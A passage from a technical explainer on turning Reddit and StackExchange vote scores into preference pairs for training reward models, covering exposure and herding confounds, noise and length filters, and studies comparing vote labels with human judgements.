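2. Estimate how later votes depend on those predicted values, again taking the author's reputation into account.

If the instruments are valid, the predictions vary because of when people posted the answers, not how good the answers were. Compared with the instrumental-variable estimates, ordinary regression underestimated the effect of initial position by a factor of up to 1.9 and overestimated the effect of early votes by a factor of 1.8 to 2.3. Some of the apparent herding was therefore probably just good answers continuing to attract votes.

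A valid instrument must be related to the suspected cause, affect the outcome only through it, and share no causes with the outcome. The data can confirm only the first condition. Dev and colleagues argue that posting the second answer to a question affects that answer's early votes but has no direct effect on later ones. This is questionable, because people who answer later may write better answers, in which case posting order also affects later votes through quality. Experts may also answer faster. The researchers adjust for expertise by including the author's reputation, which they acknowledge is an imperfect measure.

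They also found that an author's gold badges, which Stack Exchange displays beside each answer, increased the answer's votes. Neither the timestamp rule nor random order corrects for this. A reward model given only the text could learn to favor the writing style of well-known users, even if readers were voting partly because of who wrote the answer.

The study estimates average effects for a whole site, not how many people saw a particular answer. A developer could subtract the estimated effects of position and early votes from each answer's score before forming pairs. Dev and colleagues suggest that platforms could use such estimates to correct votes, but they also found that the effects differ between communities, so an adjustment estimated on the mathematics site might not suit the English one.

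### Random order and hidden scores

A forum can prevent some of these problems by changing what voters see. Reddit's moderators can put a thread in contest mode, which shows the comments in random order and hides their scores. While two comments are both in the thread, they have the same chance of appearing near the top, so neither should get more views because of its position.

The earlier comment keeps its head start, but the timestamp rule works best in this situation. The proof's main assumption is that the later comment doesn't have more views than the earlier one, and here that holds apart from chance. If the developer also knew the earlier comment's score when the later one appeared, they could count only the votes cast after that. Both comments would then have about the same exposure, and the one with more votes could be the chosen comment regardless of posting order.

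Hiding the scores controls for herding, but only if the comments are also shown in random order. In a Reddit thread sorted by votes, readers can guess that the top comments are popular without seeing any numbers. If the scores appear later, votes cast after that may again reflect herding, and the final total doesn't separate them from the earlier votes.

Dev and colleagues review several experiments in which researchers paid people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to vote under different conditions. In one, signals of what other people liked affected an item's popularity about half as much as its position or its content did. This suggests that hiding scores without changing the order would leave the larger bias, from position, in place. But Dev and colleagues caution that such simulations do not fully represent voting on a real platform.

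Random order also spreads votes thinly. If a thread has 200 comments and each reader looks at ten, only one reader in 20 sees any given comment. With 1,000 readers and an approval rate of 4%, a comment would get about two net votes, too few to distinguish it reliably from one with an approval rate of 6%. The method therefore works best in threads with few comments or very many readers. Moderators also choose which threads use contest mode, and a competition or a vote on nominations may have little in common with the requests for advice that make up much of SHP.

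## Filters for vote noise, repeated threads and length

Even if two comments had the same audience, the less-liked one would sometimes score higher by chance. Developers reduce this noise by leaving out pairs with few votes or a small score difference. Many also limit how many pairs they take from one thread, and some adjust for length, because longer replies tend to score higher.

### Luck in small scores

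Suppose readers like two comments equally, so each upvote is as likely to go to one as to the other. If the comments share 10 upvotes, a given one gets at least 7 of them about 17% of the time. If they share 100, it gets at least 70 about 0.004% of the time. A 7-to-3 ratio could easily be luck with 10 upvotes but almost certainly isn't with 100, so a threshold on the ratio also needs a minimum number of votes.

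A developer can combine the two by comparing the lead with the size of lead that luck usually produces. For comments with $n_1$ and $n_2$ upvotes, this is

$$z = \frac{n_2 - n_1}{\sqrt{n_1 + n_2}}$$

A vote split of 7 to 3 gives a $z$ of 1.3, while 70 to 30 gives 4. A given comment would reach a $z$ of 2 by chance about 3% of the time. A comment with twice as many votes as its rival reaches this level at 24 to 12, and one with a third more votes reaches it at 112 to 84.

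Downvotes add noise that a net score doesn't show. If two comments have 20 and 10 upvotes and no downvotes, $z$ is 1.8. If they instead have 60 and 50 upvotes and 40 downvotes each, their net scores are still 20 and 10, but the lead now comes from 190 votes and $z$ falls to 0.7.

Reddit's extra point also matters most when scores are low. Scores of 2 and 1 have a ratio of 2, although the first comment has a single net vote from other users and the second has none. In general, for a score ratio of at least 2, the net votes must satisfy

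$$\frac{n_2 + 1}{n_1 + 1} \ge 2, \quad \text{or} \quad n_2 \ge 2n_1 + 1$$

If its rival has 2 net votes, a comment needs 5, or 2.5 times as many. If the rival has 100, it needs 201, or just over twice as many. The extra point raises the required ratio for small counts, but 5 votes to 2 is still weak evidence.

### The thresholds in use

SHP requires a score of at least 2 for each comment and sets no minimum ratio between the two scores in a pair. Stanford's data card suggests that developers consider training only on pairs above a certain ratio, such as 2. Kumar and colleagues required a ratio of 2 for ComPRed but list no minimum score. For LitBench, Fein and colleagues required at least 10 upvotes for each story and a difference of at least 25% of the winner's upvotes. The winner therefore has at least 14 upvotes and at least about 1.33 times as many as the loser.

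The table gives the weakest pair that each rule accepts, treating all counts as Reddit scores. The last column is the chance that a given one of the two comments would do at least this well if readers liked both comments equally and nobody downvoted.

| Rule | Weakest pair by score | Net votes from others | Chance by luck |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHP | 3 and 2 | 2 and 1 | 50% |
| SHP with a ratio of 2 | 4 and 2 | 3 and 1 | 31% |
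| ComPRed | 2 and 1 | 1 and 0 | 50% |
| LitBench | 14 and 10 | 13 and 9 | 26% |

Each rule admits some pairs whose order could easily be due to chance. LitBench's weakest pairs are only a little more reliable than SHP's, because its low required ratio offsets most of the benefit of its much higher minimum. Most pairs will be stronger than these, and a developer who wants to exclude the weakest can set a threshold on $z$ instead.

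A high minimum upvote count biases the data toward popular questions. Wang and colleagues found that most StackExchange replies had fewer than 10 upvotes, so LitBench's minimum would remove most of that data. A high minimum also does not correct for unequal exposure.

Askell and colleagues rounded StackExchange scores, which filters out narrow leads mainly between answers with many upvotes. An answer with 5 upvotes still ranks above one with 4, and an answer with 1 ranks above one with none, so many of the least reliable comparisons remain.

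Other methods keep the narrow leads but give them less influence. *VPO* (2024) uses SHP's scores to calculate a target probability for each pair, instead of treating every win as certain. If the target were the chosen comment's share of the two scores, a win by 54 to 52 would have a target of 0.51 and teach the model almost nothing about which comment is better. Reddit's extra point would turn net votes of 3 and 0 into scores of 4 and 1, lowering the winner's share from 100% to 80%, which is more sensible given only three votes.

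*Axiomatic Preference Modeling for Longform Question Answering* (2023) uses votes to set a margin, the amount by which the model should score the chosen answer above the other. The margin is the base-10 logarithm of the vote ratio, so an answer with ten times as many votes gets a margin of 1, and one with twice as many gets about 0.3. Because the margin depends only on the ratio, 2 votes to 1 gives the same margin as 200 to 100, even though the larger counts are stronger evidence.

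### Whether clearer pairs train better models

The SHP team tested their advice on r/AskCulinary, which has 45,710 training pairs. They fine-tuned Google's FLAN-T5-xl language model on at most five pairs per post, all with a score ratio of at least 2. On test pairs with a score ratio below 3.5, this model was more accurate than one trained on more of the data, and the team saw "no real downsides" at higher ratios.

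They used the same approach for SteamSHP. According to *SteamSHP-Large*, the Hugging Face model card for the smaller SteamSHP model, they trained it on 125,000 of the 392,000 available examples because training failed on inputs that were too long and because fewer preferences with a stronger signal gave better results.

Wang and colleagues reached a different conclusion with StackExchange. They grouped pairs by difference in score, trained a model on each group, and tested the models on five sets of comparisons from reward-model benchmarks. The labels in these benchmarks come from sources such as chatbot users, GPT-4 and known solutions. The figures are percentages of pairs ranked correctly, and the last column is their unweighted average.

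| Score difference | PPE-Human | PPE-Objective | RMB | RewardBench | RM-Bench | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | 63.1 | 59.4 | 73.8 | 79.9 | 75.2 | 70.3 |
| 3–5 | 62.6 | 59.5 | 76.7 | 84.2 | 73.6 | 71.3 |
| 6–10 | 62.3 | 59.3 | 76.1 | 85.5 | 73.2 | 71.3 |
| 11 or more | 62.5 | 60.5 | 74.2 | 85.2 | 71.1 | 70.7 |

Reward models trained on pairs with the smallest differences in upvote score did 4 to 6 points worse on RewardBench but best on RM-Bench, and the averages are within about a point of each other. Wang and colleagues conclude that the score difference doesn't matter, which is slightly too strong given the RewardBench results.

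The two results can be reconciled. The SHP team tested on votes from the subreddit they had trained on, while Wang and colleagues tested on judgments from elsewhere. A benchmark score depends only on which reply gets the higher reward, and random errors in a minority of labels leave that order intact if there is enough data to average them out. The errors are less likely to average out over a few tens of thousands of pairs from one subreddit, many of which repeat the same comments. The SHP team also changed two things at once, so some of their improvement may come from the limit of five pairs per post.

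The groups are also based on the difference between scores, whereas SHP's threshold is based on their ratio. Scores of 3 and 1 differ by only 2 but would pass SHP's threshold, while 101 and 100 would fail it, as would 211 and 200, which differ by 11. Because most StackExchange replies have few votes, many pairs with a small difference probably have a large ratio. Some of the smallest differences also consist of the asker's acceptance, which Wang and colleagues count as one vote but which may be more informative about an answer than an ordinary upvote.

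Exposure could also explain some of the disagreement. Wang and colleagues set no condition on posting time, so their widest leads may include many old answers that had more readers. A wide lead rules out luck but not this advantage. Selecting wider leads should help more in SHP, where the timestamp rule has already removed pairs in which the earlier comment scored higher. SHP-2 applies the rule to both Reddit and StackExchange, so researchers could use it to test the effect of the score ratio on each platform separately.

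StackExchange votes may also contain less harmful noise before any filtering. In another experiment, Wang and colleagues used an existing reward model to remove pairs where it disagreed with the votes. This raised accuracy on RewardBench from 69.0% to 85.4% for data from Quora, another question-and-answer site, but only from 84.4% to 84.9% for StackExchange.

They nevertheless argue against such filtering because it replaces the forum's preferences with the filter's. When they trained models on the pairs that the filter had removed, the models were right on only 16% to 20% of RewardBench. They take this as a sign that the removed pairs contain real but opposite preferences. But random votes could produce the same result. The filter removes exactly those pairs whose labels differ from its own, so a model trained on them learns the opposite of the filter's labels, whatever produced the labels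 in the removed pairs.

### Many pairs from one thread

The number of possible pairs grows roughly with the square of the number of comments. A thread with 5 comments has 10 pairs, while one with 50 has 1,225. If a developer used every pair, one thread of 50 comments would outweigh a hundred threads of 5. The timestamp rule removes many of these pairs but leaves the imbalance. According to Stanford's data card, the number of comments per post follows a Pareto distribution, in which a few posts have a large share of the total, so SHP has a limit of 50 comments per post.

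Those 1,225 pairs contain much less information than 1,225 pairs from different threads, because every label comes from the same 50 scores. If a few lucky votes lift one comment above ten better ones, they can create ten wrong labels. The model also trains on the same text repeatedly, so it can learn to recognize a particular comment as a winner without learning why people liked it, which won't help with new questions. Stanford suggests few passes through the data for the same reason.

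A cap of five pairs per thread removes most of the imbalance. In the example with one large thread and a hundred small ones, the large thread's share falls from 55% of the pairs to 1%. The r/AskAcademia thread about long presentations would supply 5 pairs instead of 57. Kumar and colleagues choose their five pairs at random, and *VPO* describes five as the convention.

The number seems to be a rule of thumb. A cap lowers the weight of popular questions, which is useful if the model must answer many kinds of question, but it also discards comparisons from the threads with the most voters. A developer could get a similar balance by keeping all the pairs and giving each pair from a large thread less weight. *Axiomatic Preference Modeling for Longform Question Answering* instead puts all the pairs from one question into the same batch, the set of examples used for a single update of the model.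 Grouping the repeated answers this way should reduce memorization, although large threads still supply more pairs.

LitBench has little repetition, even though Fein and colleagues describe no cap on it. Its 43,827 training pairs use 50,309 different stories, so each story appears in fewer than two pairs on average, compared with nearly six for each comment in the r/AskAcademia thread.

### Longer replies

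Fein and colleagues took LitBench's training pairs from an existing collection of r/WritingPrompts stories written before 2023. For the test set, they gathered newer stories through Reddit's search. They removed stories with fewer than 10 upvotes, fewer than 50 words or more than 2,048 tokens (words or pieces of words), then formed pairs using the 25% difference and the timestamp rule. Always picking the longer story would have been right in 65.25% of the remaining pairs.

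Fein and colleagues balanced the pairs so that length alone no longer predicted the label. They sorted the pairs into 100 groups by difference in length, then deleted pairs until the winner was longer by a given amount as often as it was shorter by that amount. For example, if the winner was about 200 words longer in 600 pairs and about 200 words shorter in 400, deleting 200 of the first kind would leave 400 of each. Since 65.25% of winners were longer at the start, balancing had to remove at least 30% of the pairs. When they skipped this step, the model they trained picked the longer story in most cases.

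The same shortcut can change what a chatbot writes. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) trained a reward model on 100,000 StackExchange pairs labeled by upvotes and used it to train a chatbot, whose average answer grew from 203 to 257 tokens. They also trained a version with a reward that measured only how close an answer came to a target length. In simulated comparisons, this version beat the original chatbot 59% of the time, against 58% for the version trained with the reward model. The judges were language models, which may have favored longer answers themselves, but the result suggests that a reward model can look successful while adding little beyond length.

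Length is also a problem outside forum votes. *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* (2024) found that chosen replies were generally longer in 14 common preference datasets. The timestamp rule could add to the imbalance if later stories tend to be longer. A developer could check this by counting how often the later story is longer in pairs selected without using the scores.

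If readers prefer longer answers for good reasons, balancing for length removes real information. An answer may be long because it explains each step or covers an exception that a shorter one misses. Wang and colleagues found a weak positive correlation between length and upvotes on StackExchange, which they attribute to the greater effort behind longer replies. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) leaves open whether human preferences are independent of length, since people often rate detailed explanations above brief ones.

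In the Bradley–Terry model, a 65.25% chance of winning corresponds to a reward difference of 0.63. If that figure reflected what readers truly wanted, balancing would reduce the average advantage of longer stories to zero. It would also make detail look less valuable than it is, since balancing deletes only pairs that the longer story won, perhaps often because of its richer plot or description.

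Singhal and colleagues balanced their StackExchange pairs in a similar way. The correlation between reward and length fell from 0.55 to −0.09, but accuracy also fell, from 70% to 61.9%. Some of this loss may be harmless, because longer answers also win more often in unbalanced test data and the model could no longer use length to predict the winner. The rest could come from losing information about quality or from having fewer pairs, and the accuracy figures don't show how much each cause contributed.

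A developer can also account for length without deleting pairs. *Data Selection for LLM Alignment Using Fine-Grained Preferences* (2025) combines balanced sampling with a reward split into two parts:

$$r(x, y) = r_q(x, y) + \rho \times \text{length}(y)$$

Here $r_q$ is the quality of reply $y$ to prompt $x$, and $\rho$ sets how much length counts. During training, the length term accounts for part of each label, so the quality term is pushed less toward tracking length. Like balancing, this can overcorrect if length and quality are truly correlated. Kumar and colleagues use a milder filter, dropping a pair only if one comment has more than five times as many sentences as the other. That excludes extreme mismatches but would leave most of an imbalance like LitBench's.

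With enough data, a model may also learn on its own to rely less on length. Early in training, Wang and colleagues' model was right on 82% of the pairs where the chosen answer was longer but only 57% of those where it was shorter. Its accuracy on the shorter-answer pairs rose steadily as training continued, while its accuracy on the others stayed about the same. The model's choices still remained more strongly correlated with length than the voters' choices were. The voters' correlation is a better target than zero, since a model that matches it has not exaggerated readers' preference for long answers. But Wang and colleagues trained on 15 million pairs, and a dataset the size of LitBench may be too small for a model to unlearn its reliance on length without help.

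## How well the labels match human judgement

Researchers can check upvote labels by training a reward model on some of them and measuring how often it predicts the rest. They can also ask people who haven't seen the votes which of two replies they prefer. Most published accuracy figures come from the first method, which needs no new judges but measures only agreement with the votes.

### Predicting held-out votes

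According to Stanford, the larger SteamSHP model, with 3 billion parameters, is right on 72.8% of its test data, and the smaller one, with 780 million, on 72.0%. ATYUN's *SteamSHP flan t5 xl*, a translated copy of the larger model's card, says the average covers both Reddit votes and test data from HH-RLHF, where individual annotators compared machine-written replies. The test leaves out about a tenth of the examples because they were too long for the model. Accuracy varies by subreddit. For example, it is 72% on r/AskCulinary and 77% on r/AskHR.

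Kumar and colleagues trained reward models on ComPRed using Meta's Llama 2 7B, which has more than twice as many parameters as the larger SteamSHP model. Their models scored between 63.3% and 66.2%, depending on the topic and on whether the input included the subreddit's name.

The gap in accuracy does not show that SHP has the better labels, because the datasets and models also differ in other ways. SHP's subreddits mostly answer practical and academic questions, while many of ComPRed's discuss politics, gender or sexuality, where readers disagree more about what a good reply is. SHP's test pairs include replies with close scores, which are hard to predict, whereas Kumar and colleagues required a score ratio of 2 when they built their pairs. That should have made ComPRed easier, so other differences must have outweighed this advantage. SteamSHP also takes both replies as input together,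 while Kumar and colleagues' models score each reply separately. This probably explains little of the gap, since scoring replies separately lowered the larger SteamSHP model's accuracy by only about 0.6 percentage points.

A single accuracy figure also leaves open how often the model agrees with readers. Suppose that 20% of the test labels mark the reply that readers like less, and that a model predicts 72.8% of the labels. If the model predicted every one of the wrong labels, it agrees with readers on only 52.8% of the pairs. If it missed every one of them, it agrees on 92.8%. If the model's mistakes have nothing to do with the errors in the labels, its agreement with readers, $q$, satisfies

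$$0.8q + 0.2(1 - q) = 0.728$$

which gives 88%. The low figure becomes more plausible if the model has learned whatever makes the labels wrong, such as signs that a comment came later.

### LitBench's comparison of training sets

To test their filters, Fein and colleagues trained the same language model, Llama-3.2-1B, on differently filtered pairs of stories from r/WritingPrompts. They measured its accuracy on LitBench's 2,480 test pairs as the training data grew.

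| How they built the training pairs | Where accuracy levels off |
|---|---|
| By upvotes, without posting time | 65% |
| By upvotes and posting time, without balancing length | 70% |
| LitBench's full procedure | Above 70% |

The full procedure did best with the fewest pairs, 43,827, compared with 395,000 and 1.03 million in the other two sets. Fein and colleagues seem to mean that the smaller of these two sets ignores posting time and the larger uses it. The timestamp rule can only remove pairs, but the larger set apparently includes stories with fewer than 10 upvotes, which the smaller set excludes. If so, the rise from 65% to 70% does not measure the effect of the timestamp rule alone. These details come from the 2025 version of the paper, which Fein and colleagues published in conference proceedings in March 2026.

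A larger problem is that the test pairs come from the same procedure as LitBench's training pairs. In each test pair, the higher-scoring story is always the later one, and the pairs are balanced for length. A model that has learned to pick longer stories therefore loses accuracy on this test whether or not readers prefer longer stories.

The timestamp rule could produce a similar effect. Suppose the text reveals which story is newer in one test pair out of 20, and two models are each right on 70% of the other pairs. A model trained with the timestamp rule may have learned to favor newer stories, so it gets all the pairs with revealed ages right and scores 71.5% overall. A model trained mostly on pairs that the older story won may have learned the opposite, so it gets them all wrong and scores 66.5%. The gap is five points, as in Fein and colleagues' results, although the models judge stories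 equally well.

Agreement from models that never trained on the pairs is somewhat better evidence about the labels. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a general-purpose model from Anthropic, agreed with 73% of the labels, compared with 78% for the best model trained on LitBench. Claude could not have learned the quirks of the timestamp rule from training pairs, so its agreement suggests that the labels reflect something about the stories themselves. However, some of the instructions that Fein and colleagues tried asked the judge to predict Reddit's votes instead of choosing the better story. They kept whichever instructions gave each family of models the highest accuracy on vote labels.

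### Readers of machine-written stories

Fein and colleagues also compared a vote-trained model's rankings with people's choices. They took 40 prompts from LitBench, had GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o write 64 stories for each, and ranked the stories with a reward model trained on LitBench. They then showed the highest-ranked and lowest-ranked story for each prompt to 46 American and British crowd-workers, with 10 to 13 judging each pair. The workers chose the highest-ranked story 57% of the time and the lowest-ranked one 41% of the time.

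This is evidence that Reddit votes contain information about what other readers like, because the workers were not voting on Reddit and saw the stories without scores or posting times. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did no better than chance in the same study, so training on votes seems to have taught the reward model something that a general-purpose judge lacked.

The effect is small, however, for pairs taken from opposite ends of the ranking. A split of 57 to 41 corresponds to a reward difference of about 0.33 in the Bradley–Terry model. If the model's scores followed a normal distribution, the best and worst of 64 stories would be about 4.7 standard deviations apart on average, compared with 1.1 for two random stories. If the reward difference for readers is proportional to the difference in score, the model's choice between two random stories would match a reader's about 52% of the time. A chatbot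 developer who keeps the best of 64 replies would gain more than a 52% match rate implies, but training also depends on comparisons between replies of similar quality.

Fein and colleagues didn't include a model trained without the timestamp rule, so their study doesn't test the rule. They could have tested it by having models trained with and without the rule rank the same stories, then asking readers to judge the pairs on which the models disagreed.

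### Reddit and StackExchange on outside benchmarks

Wang and colleagues compared forums by training the same language model, Qwen2.5-7B, on 800,000 pairs from each. They again described no control for posting time. The table shows the percentage of pairs each model ranked correctly on the benchmarks they also used to test score differences. The labels in those benchmarks don't come from forum votes.

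| Benchmark | Reddit | Quora | StackExchange | StackExchange, mathematics only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPE-Human | 55.1 | 60.2 | 62.8 | 62.9 |
| PPE-Objective | 59.4 | 57.7 | 62.1 | 62.0 |
| RMB | 59.5 | 66.1 | 76.7 | 75.0 |
| RewardBench | 77.0 | 69.0 | 84.4 | 83.3 |
| RM-Bench | 60.7 | 60.9 | 72.5 | 75.0 |

The StackExchange model beat the Reddit model on every benchmark, by 2.7 points on PPE-Objective, which tests for correct answers, and by 17.2 on RMB, where GPT-4 supplied most of the labels. PPE-Human is the closest to a test of ordinary preferences, because its labels come from people who compared chatbot replies on Chatbot Arena. The Reddit model was right only 55.1% of the time on PPE-Human. The StackExchange model scored 62.8%, higher than the 60.2% scored by ArmoRM, an existing reward model.

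Visibility might explain part of Reddit's weaker results, if early comments there gain more from their position than early answers on StackExchange do. But the forums also differ in subject, moderation and what voters reward, so Reddit's results could have been weaker even if every reader had seen every comment. StackExchange is a professional question-and-answer site, and its answers probably resemble chatbot responses more closely than Reddit comments do.

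If early and late StackExchange answers are written in much the same way, the extra votes for early ones act like random errors, and better answers still mostly score higher. A model trained on those votes can then do well on a benchmark even if unequal exposure made many of its training labels wrong. StackExchange's good results therefore don't show that exposure was equal there either.

Researchers could get a clearer answer by training one model on StackExchange pairs chosen with the timestamp rule and another on an equal number chosen without it, then testing both on human judgements made without votes.

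### Choosing between images without seeing votes

The most direct test of Reddit scores used images instead of comments. *GuessTheKarma* (Glenski, Stoddard and colleagues, 2018) describes an online game that showed players two images from the same subreddit, with titles but no scores. Players chose the one they preferred, guessed which had scored higher on Reddit, and then saw the scores. In about a week in 2017, 2,660 players made 20,674 judgements of 400 pairs, or about 50 per pair.

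The images came from eight subreddits, including r/aww, r/funny and r/EarthPorn. In every pair, at least one image had a score in the top quarter of its subreddit, because test players had found pairs of low-scoring images too hard to judge. The game assigned images to players, so they could not seek out the ones they already cared about, as people can when they vote on Reddit.

In 68% of the pairs (95% confidence interval about 63% to 73%), most players preferred the image with the higher score. Agreement depended heavily on how far apart the scores were. When one image was in the top 5% of its subreddit and the other in the bottom half, most players preferred the higher-scoring one in nearly 90% of pairs. Among images in the top quarter, differences in score were a poor predictor of which one players would prefer.

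The overall figure of 68% therefore depends on the mix of pairs. Most pairs were less than 20 percentile points apart, and few combined a very high score with a low one. More pairs of the latter kind would probably have raised the overall figure, but their small number makes the 90% figure less certain.

Some of the disagreement comes from pairs that people liked about equally. If 52% of all viewers prefer one image, a random group of 50 will fail to give it a majority about 44% of the time. If 70% prefer it, that almost never happens. Reddit's scores matched the majority in about 60% of the pairs where players agreed least and 75% of those where they agreed most, so the mismatches included some clear preferences as well as close ones.

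Individual players agreed with the scores much less often than the majority choice did. Players preferred the higher-scoring image only 54% of the time, but when they guessed which image had scored higher, they were right 60.6% of the time. They may have known that Reddit rewards some things they didn't like. But even if scores measured average preference perfectly, people's guesses would probably match them more often than their own preferences would, because a good guesser sets aside tastes that few others share. Frequent Reddit users did no better than people who didn't use the site.

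Many of the images were hosted on Imgur, which counts views. The image with more views was the majority's choice in 64.7% of pairs and had the higher score in 86.3%. Glenski and colleagues test scores and views separately. Dividing each image's score by its views would give a rough approval rate, and checking whether that rate predicted players' choices better would directly test the visibility confound. The test would be imperfect because people can also reach Imgur from outside Reddit.

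Scores matched players' choices less often in larger subreddits. Glenski and colleagues suggest that a post there faces more competition and depends more on the site's ranking to be seen. The comparison covers only eight subreddits, so it is weak evidence that visibility caused the difference.

Glenski and colleagues compare their experiment with a simulated music market by Salganik, Dodds and Watts, which ranked songs by earlier downloads. The songs that people liked best when judging independently rarely ended up at the bottom, and the least liked rarely stayed at the top, but the order in between was unpredictable. In contrast, a study of YouTube by Figueiredo and colleagues found that a large difference in views didn't reliably indicate which of two videos most people would prefer.

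Preference pairs made from comments could match readers' choices more or less often than these images did. Comment scores should be easier to compare, because two comments in a thread share much of their audience, while two images posted months apart may not. The timestamp rule might improve them further. But choosing between two answers about tax law takes more time and knowledge than choosing between two cat pictures. The players also differed from the original voters. Many came from a subreddit about web games, and they judged the images years after the original votes.

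### Experts on upvoted answers

In earlier human evaluations of ELI5, the dataset of answers from r/explainlikeimfive, annotators often didn't know the subject of the question, which made it hard for them to tell whether an answer was correct. *Hurdles to Progress in Long-form Question Answering* (2021) reports that most of them were computer science graduate students. They took about two minutes per pair of answers and thought experts would judge better.

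*A Critical Evaluation of Evaluations for Long-form Question Answering* (2023) describes a test in which experts in seven fields compared pairs of answers and explained their choices. In biology, three experts preferred the highly upvoted answer to another human-written one 76.7% of the time. This is encouraging because experts are more likely than ordinary voters to notice a mistake.

The 76.7% figure could come from as few as 30 judgements, with 23 favoring the upvoted answer. If those 30 judgements were independent, the 95% Wilson interval would run from about 59% to 88%. Biology may also not be typical, since votes could be a worse guide in fields where wrong answers are more persuasive.

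The experts didn't always agree with one another either. Their Fleiss' kappa was 0.52, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. If they chose the first and second answers in a pair about equally often, two experts agreed about 76% of the time. An expert would then have agreed with the votes about as often as with another expert. The comparison is rough, because the reported kappa may also cover pairs that included a machine-written answer.

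### What votes reward besides helpfulness

People upvote comments for reasons other than how well they answer a question. Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, looked for these reasons in seven preference datasets, including Reddit votes from SHP. They removed questions with objectively correct answers, such as mathematics problems. They then trained a sparse autoencoder, a small neural network that breaks down the difference between two replies into a few features. A language model described each feature, and the researchers estimated how each one changed a reply's chance of being chosen, holding length constant.

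| Feature of the Reddit comment | Change in win rate | How often it occurs |
|---|---|---|
| Anecdotes or encouragement instead of practical guidance | +10 points | 18% |
| A definitive, unqualified answer | +8 points | 12% |
| Informal language or slang | +7 points | 10% |
| A joke or one-liner instead of advice | +3 points | 11% |

Chatbot Arena's users favored flippant jokes, as Reddit's did, but other groups had different preferences. Jokes made a reply less likely to be preferred in HH-RLHF, and an informal tone did the same in PRISM, a dataset of conversations about values and controversial subjects. A developer who mixes these datasets trains a model on labels that partly contradict one another.

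*The Wisdom of the Loudest* seems to reach the opposite conclusion about Reddit. It compares the language of comments with their score rank within the same thread. Formal comments tended to rank higher, while comments about personal experience or with positive emotion tended to rank lower. Toxic comments and those with negative emotion also ranked higher, but only very slightly.

Posting time might explain part of the contradiction. On the mental-health subreddits, Ye and colleagues found that empathy and personal experience became slightly more common after the first hour. If personal stories also come later elsewhere, they would rank lower within a whole thread because fewer people see them. SHP could still favor them, because its chosen comments are nearly always the later ones. *The Wisdom of the Loudest* describes no adjustment for a comment's age in its votes analysis, and Movva and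 colleagues adjust only for length.

The two studies also sample different comments. SHP contains only top-level comments from 18 subreddits, while the audit includes replies to other comments and draws on thousands of communities. The audit's measure of personal experience counts words such as first-person pronouns, which practical answers can also contain. Movva and colleagues caution that their features may not cause people to prefer a comment. But a reward model can learn a feature that only correlates with the label, so the association matters even if the feature didn't influence votes.

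The preference for definitive answers is especially concerning when readers can't check the facts. Stanford warns that the preferred comment in SHP isn't necessarily the more factual one, and that most comments cite no sources. r/AskHistorians is an exception because its moderators expect citations. A model trained on the other subreddits could learn to sound certain without becoming more accurate.

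Votes also reflect the tastes of each subreddit. In a political subreddit, for example, an upvote may simply mean that the reader agrees with the comment. Kumar and colleagues' reward models became more accurate when they were given each pair's subreddit. Accuracy rose from 63.3% to 64.5% for gender and sexuality, from 64.1% to 65.2% for history, and from 63.4% to 64.2% for politics, but only from 66.1% to 66.2% for science. The gains are small, perhaps because the model can often infer the subreddit from the post.

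Stanford researchers likewise expect a model trained on one subreddit, such as cooking, to do poorly on an unrelated one, such as cars. But when Wang and colleagues trained one model only on mathematics answers and another on all of StackExchange, the two scored about the same on general benchmarks. Voters on StackExchange's mathematics site may reward qualities that matter in most subjects, such as answering the question fully.

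Whether a developer should remove a model's preference for humor depends on what the model is for. Fein and colleagues read 50 LitBench pairs and found that winning stories often had a surprising twist, a punchline or clever wordplay. Many losing stories were dry or confusing, but grammatical errors didn't generally distinguish them from the winners. Humor is part of what makes a short story good, but a joke in place of medical advice may get votes without helping the person who asked.

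### Vote totals and majority preferences

Herding can make a comment's score differ from the total that independent votes would produce. Stanford adds that it is unclear whether a displayed score changes a voter's preference permanently or temporarily.

Even if people voted independently, the reply with the most upvotes wouldn't always be the one that most readers prefer. Suppose 100 people read both a careful answer and a joke without seeing any scores. Sixty slightly prefer the careful answer, but only 15 of them upvote it. The other 40 strongly prefer the joke, and 30 of them upvote it. The joke wins by 30 upvotes to 15, although most readers would have chosen the careful answer in a direct comparison.

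Exposure is equal in this example, so neither view counts nor the timestamp rule would correct the label. The score gives more weight to people who feel strongly enough to vote, which a developer may not want. GuessTheKarma avoided this weighting because every player chose between the two images, even players who might never have voted on either.
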